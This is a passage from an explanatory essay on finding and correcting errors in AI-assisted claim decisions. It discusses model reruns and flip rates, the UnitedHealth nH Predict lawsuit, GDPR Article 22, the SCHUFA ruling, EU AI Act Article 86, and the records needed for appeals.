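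Finding everyone affected is harder with a learned model. Once officials accepted that averaging was wrong, they could search for the debts that relied on it. They may have nothing similar to search for when a model has a misconception, because the model's written reasons may vary or not mention it. The office could rerun old claims through a corrected model and review those whose decisions changed. But at the office's flip rate of 3.2 percent, about 640 of 20,000 decisions would change by chance, compared with about 200 that the burst-pipe fault had affected. Running each claim several times would separate most lasting changes from chance ones.

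Removing a fault from a model is also less certain. Programmers can delete an averaging formula, but retraining a model to stop one mistake may introduce others. The office should test the new version on old claims with known answers, including claims the previous version decided correctly.

### Denials of nursing care

The plaintiffs in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* allege that the American insurer used a tool called nH Predict to override doctors and cut off nursing care too early. The tool estimates patients' needs as they recover from illness or injury. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum denies the allegation and says that qualified physicians make the decisions, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

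The 2023 complaint alleged that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal a denial, but that more than 90 percent of appeals succeed. If both figures are right, appeals establish errors in at most about two of every 1,000 denials. Michigan's experience is a reason not to assume that the other 998 were right, but it does not show that they were wrong. Auditing a random sample of them would provide much better evidence of how many were wrong than the overturn rate does.

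The plaintiffs needed a court order to get records on how UnitedHealth used the tool, including whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgement. A magistrate judge issued the order in March 2026, more than two years after the case began, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and seeking class certification. The two sides were still arguing over which defences UnitedHealth could raise when the plaintiffs filed their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) in August. The case has so far produced allegations and denials about wrongful refusals, but no measured error rate.

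### What the law gives the person affected

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

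A company does not necessarily avoid Article 22 by having its software produce only a score and leaving the formal decision to someone else. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated the probability that people would meet their payment commitments. Lenders used these scores. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it, as Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-making Under the GDPR* explains. The agency that produces the score then has the duties under Article 22.

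The SCHUFA ruling could matter to the claims office if the office bought its model from a vendor. The vendor might say that it only recommends a refusal, while the office says that a clerk decides. If the clerks almost always follow the recommendation, a court could treat the vendor's output as the decision. Courts have yet to settle how far the ruling's reasoning extends beyond credit scores.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most of the Act's listed high-risk systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right may have little practical effect before the postponed rules for those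 systems begin to apply in December 2027, and it would not cover the office's water-damage claims.

An explanation can help a claimant find an error, but Article 86 does not itself require the organisation to reverse the decision. Both articles also give a person rights only over the decision made about them. A successful claim under either may expose a fault that affected thousands of people, but neither article requires the organisation to look for the others affected.

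### What an appeal needs on file

A clerk who handles an appeal cannot find out what happened by running the claim again, because the output may vary or the provider may have replaced the model. The office therefore has to save the evidence when it makes the decision.

| What the office keeps | What a clerk can establish from it |
|---|---|
| The original documents and the exact text and figures the model received | Whether a scan or transcription was wrong |
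| The model version, settings, instructions and the office's rules at the time | Which other claims went through the same system |
| The complete output, including reasons, votes and verifier results | What the model decided and on what stated grounds |
| Who reviewed the decision, what they saw and what they changed | Whether a person examined the case |
| When the decision took effect and whether the notice arrived | Whether the claimant had a fair chance to respond |

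MiDAS kept part of such a record. The word "batch" beside a stage of a case meant that the software had completed it automatically, so investigators could tell the software's actions from those of staff. But the notices to claimants did not explain why the agency thought they had acted intentionally, so claimants had little to argue against.

The model's written reasons may not be what caused its output, but they are still useful because a clerk can check whether the policy contains the exclusion they cite. The clerk should then decide the appeal from the documents rather than by running the model again.

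Reruns are more useful for deciding what to do after the appeal. If the clerk finds that a refusal was wrong, they can run the same claim ten times on the saved version of the model. If the model refuses it all ten times, the error is almost certainly repeatable, and the office should look for other claimants with similar files. If it refuses only twice, the claim is probably one of the unstable ones. When the provider has withdrawn the old version, the clerk has to rely on the stored output and on similar decisions from the same period.

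The office has to keep these records for at least as long as claimants can appeal, and longer if it may reopen old cases itself. MiDAS checked claims going back six years, by which time many people would have lost their payslips. But the files also contain bank details and medical reports, so keeping them longer increases the harm a leak could do. The office can limit that risk by restricting who can open the files and deleting them on a fixed date unless an appeal or audit is still under way.
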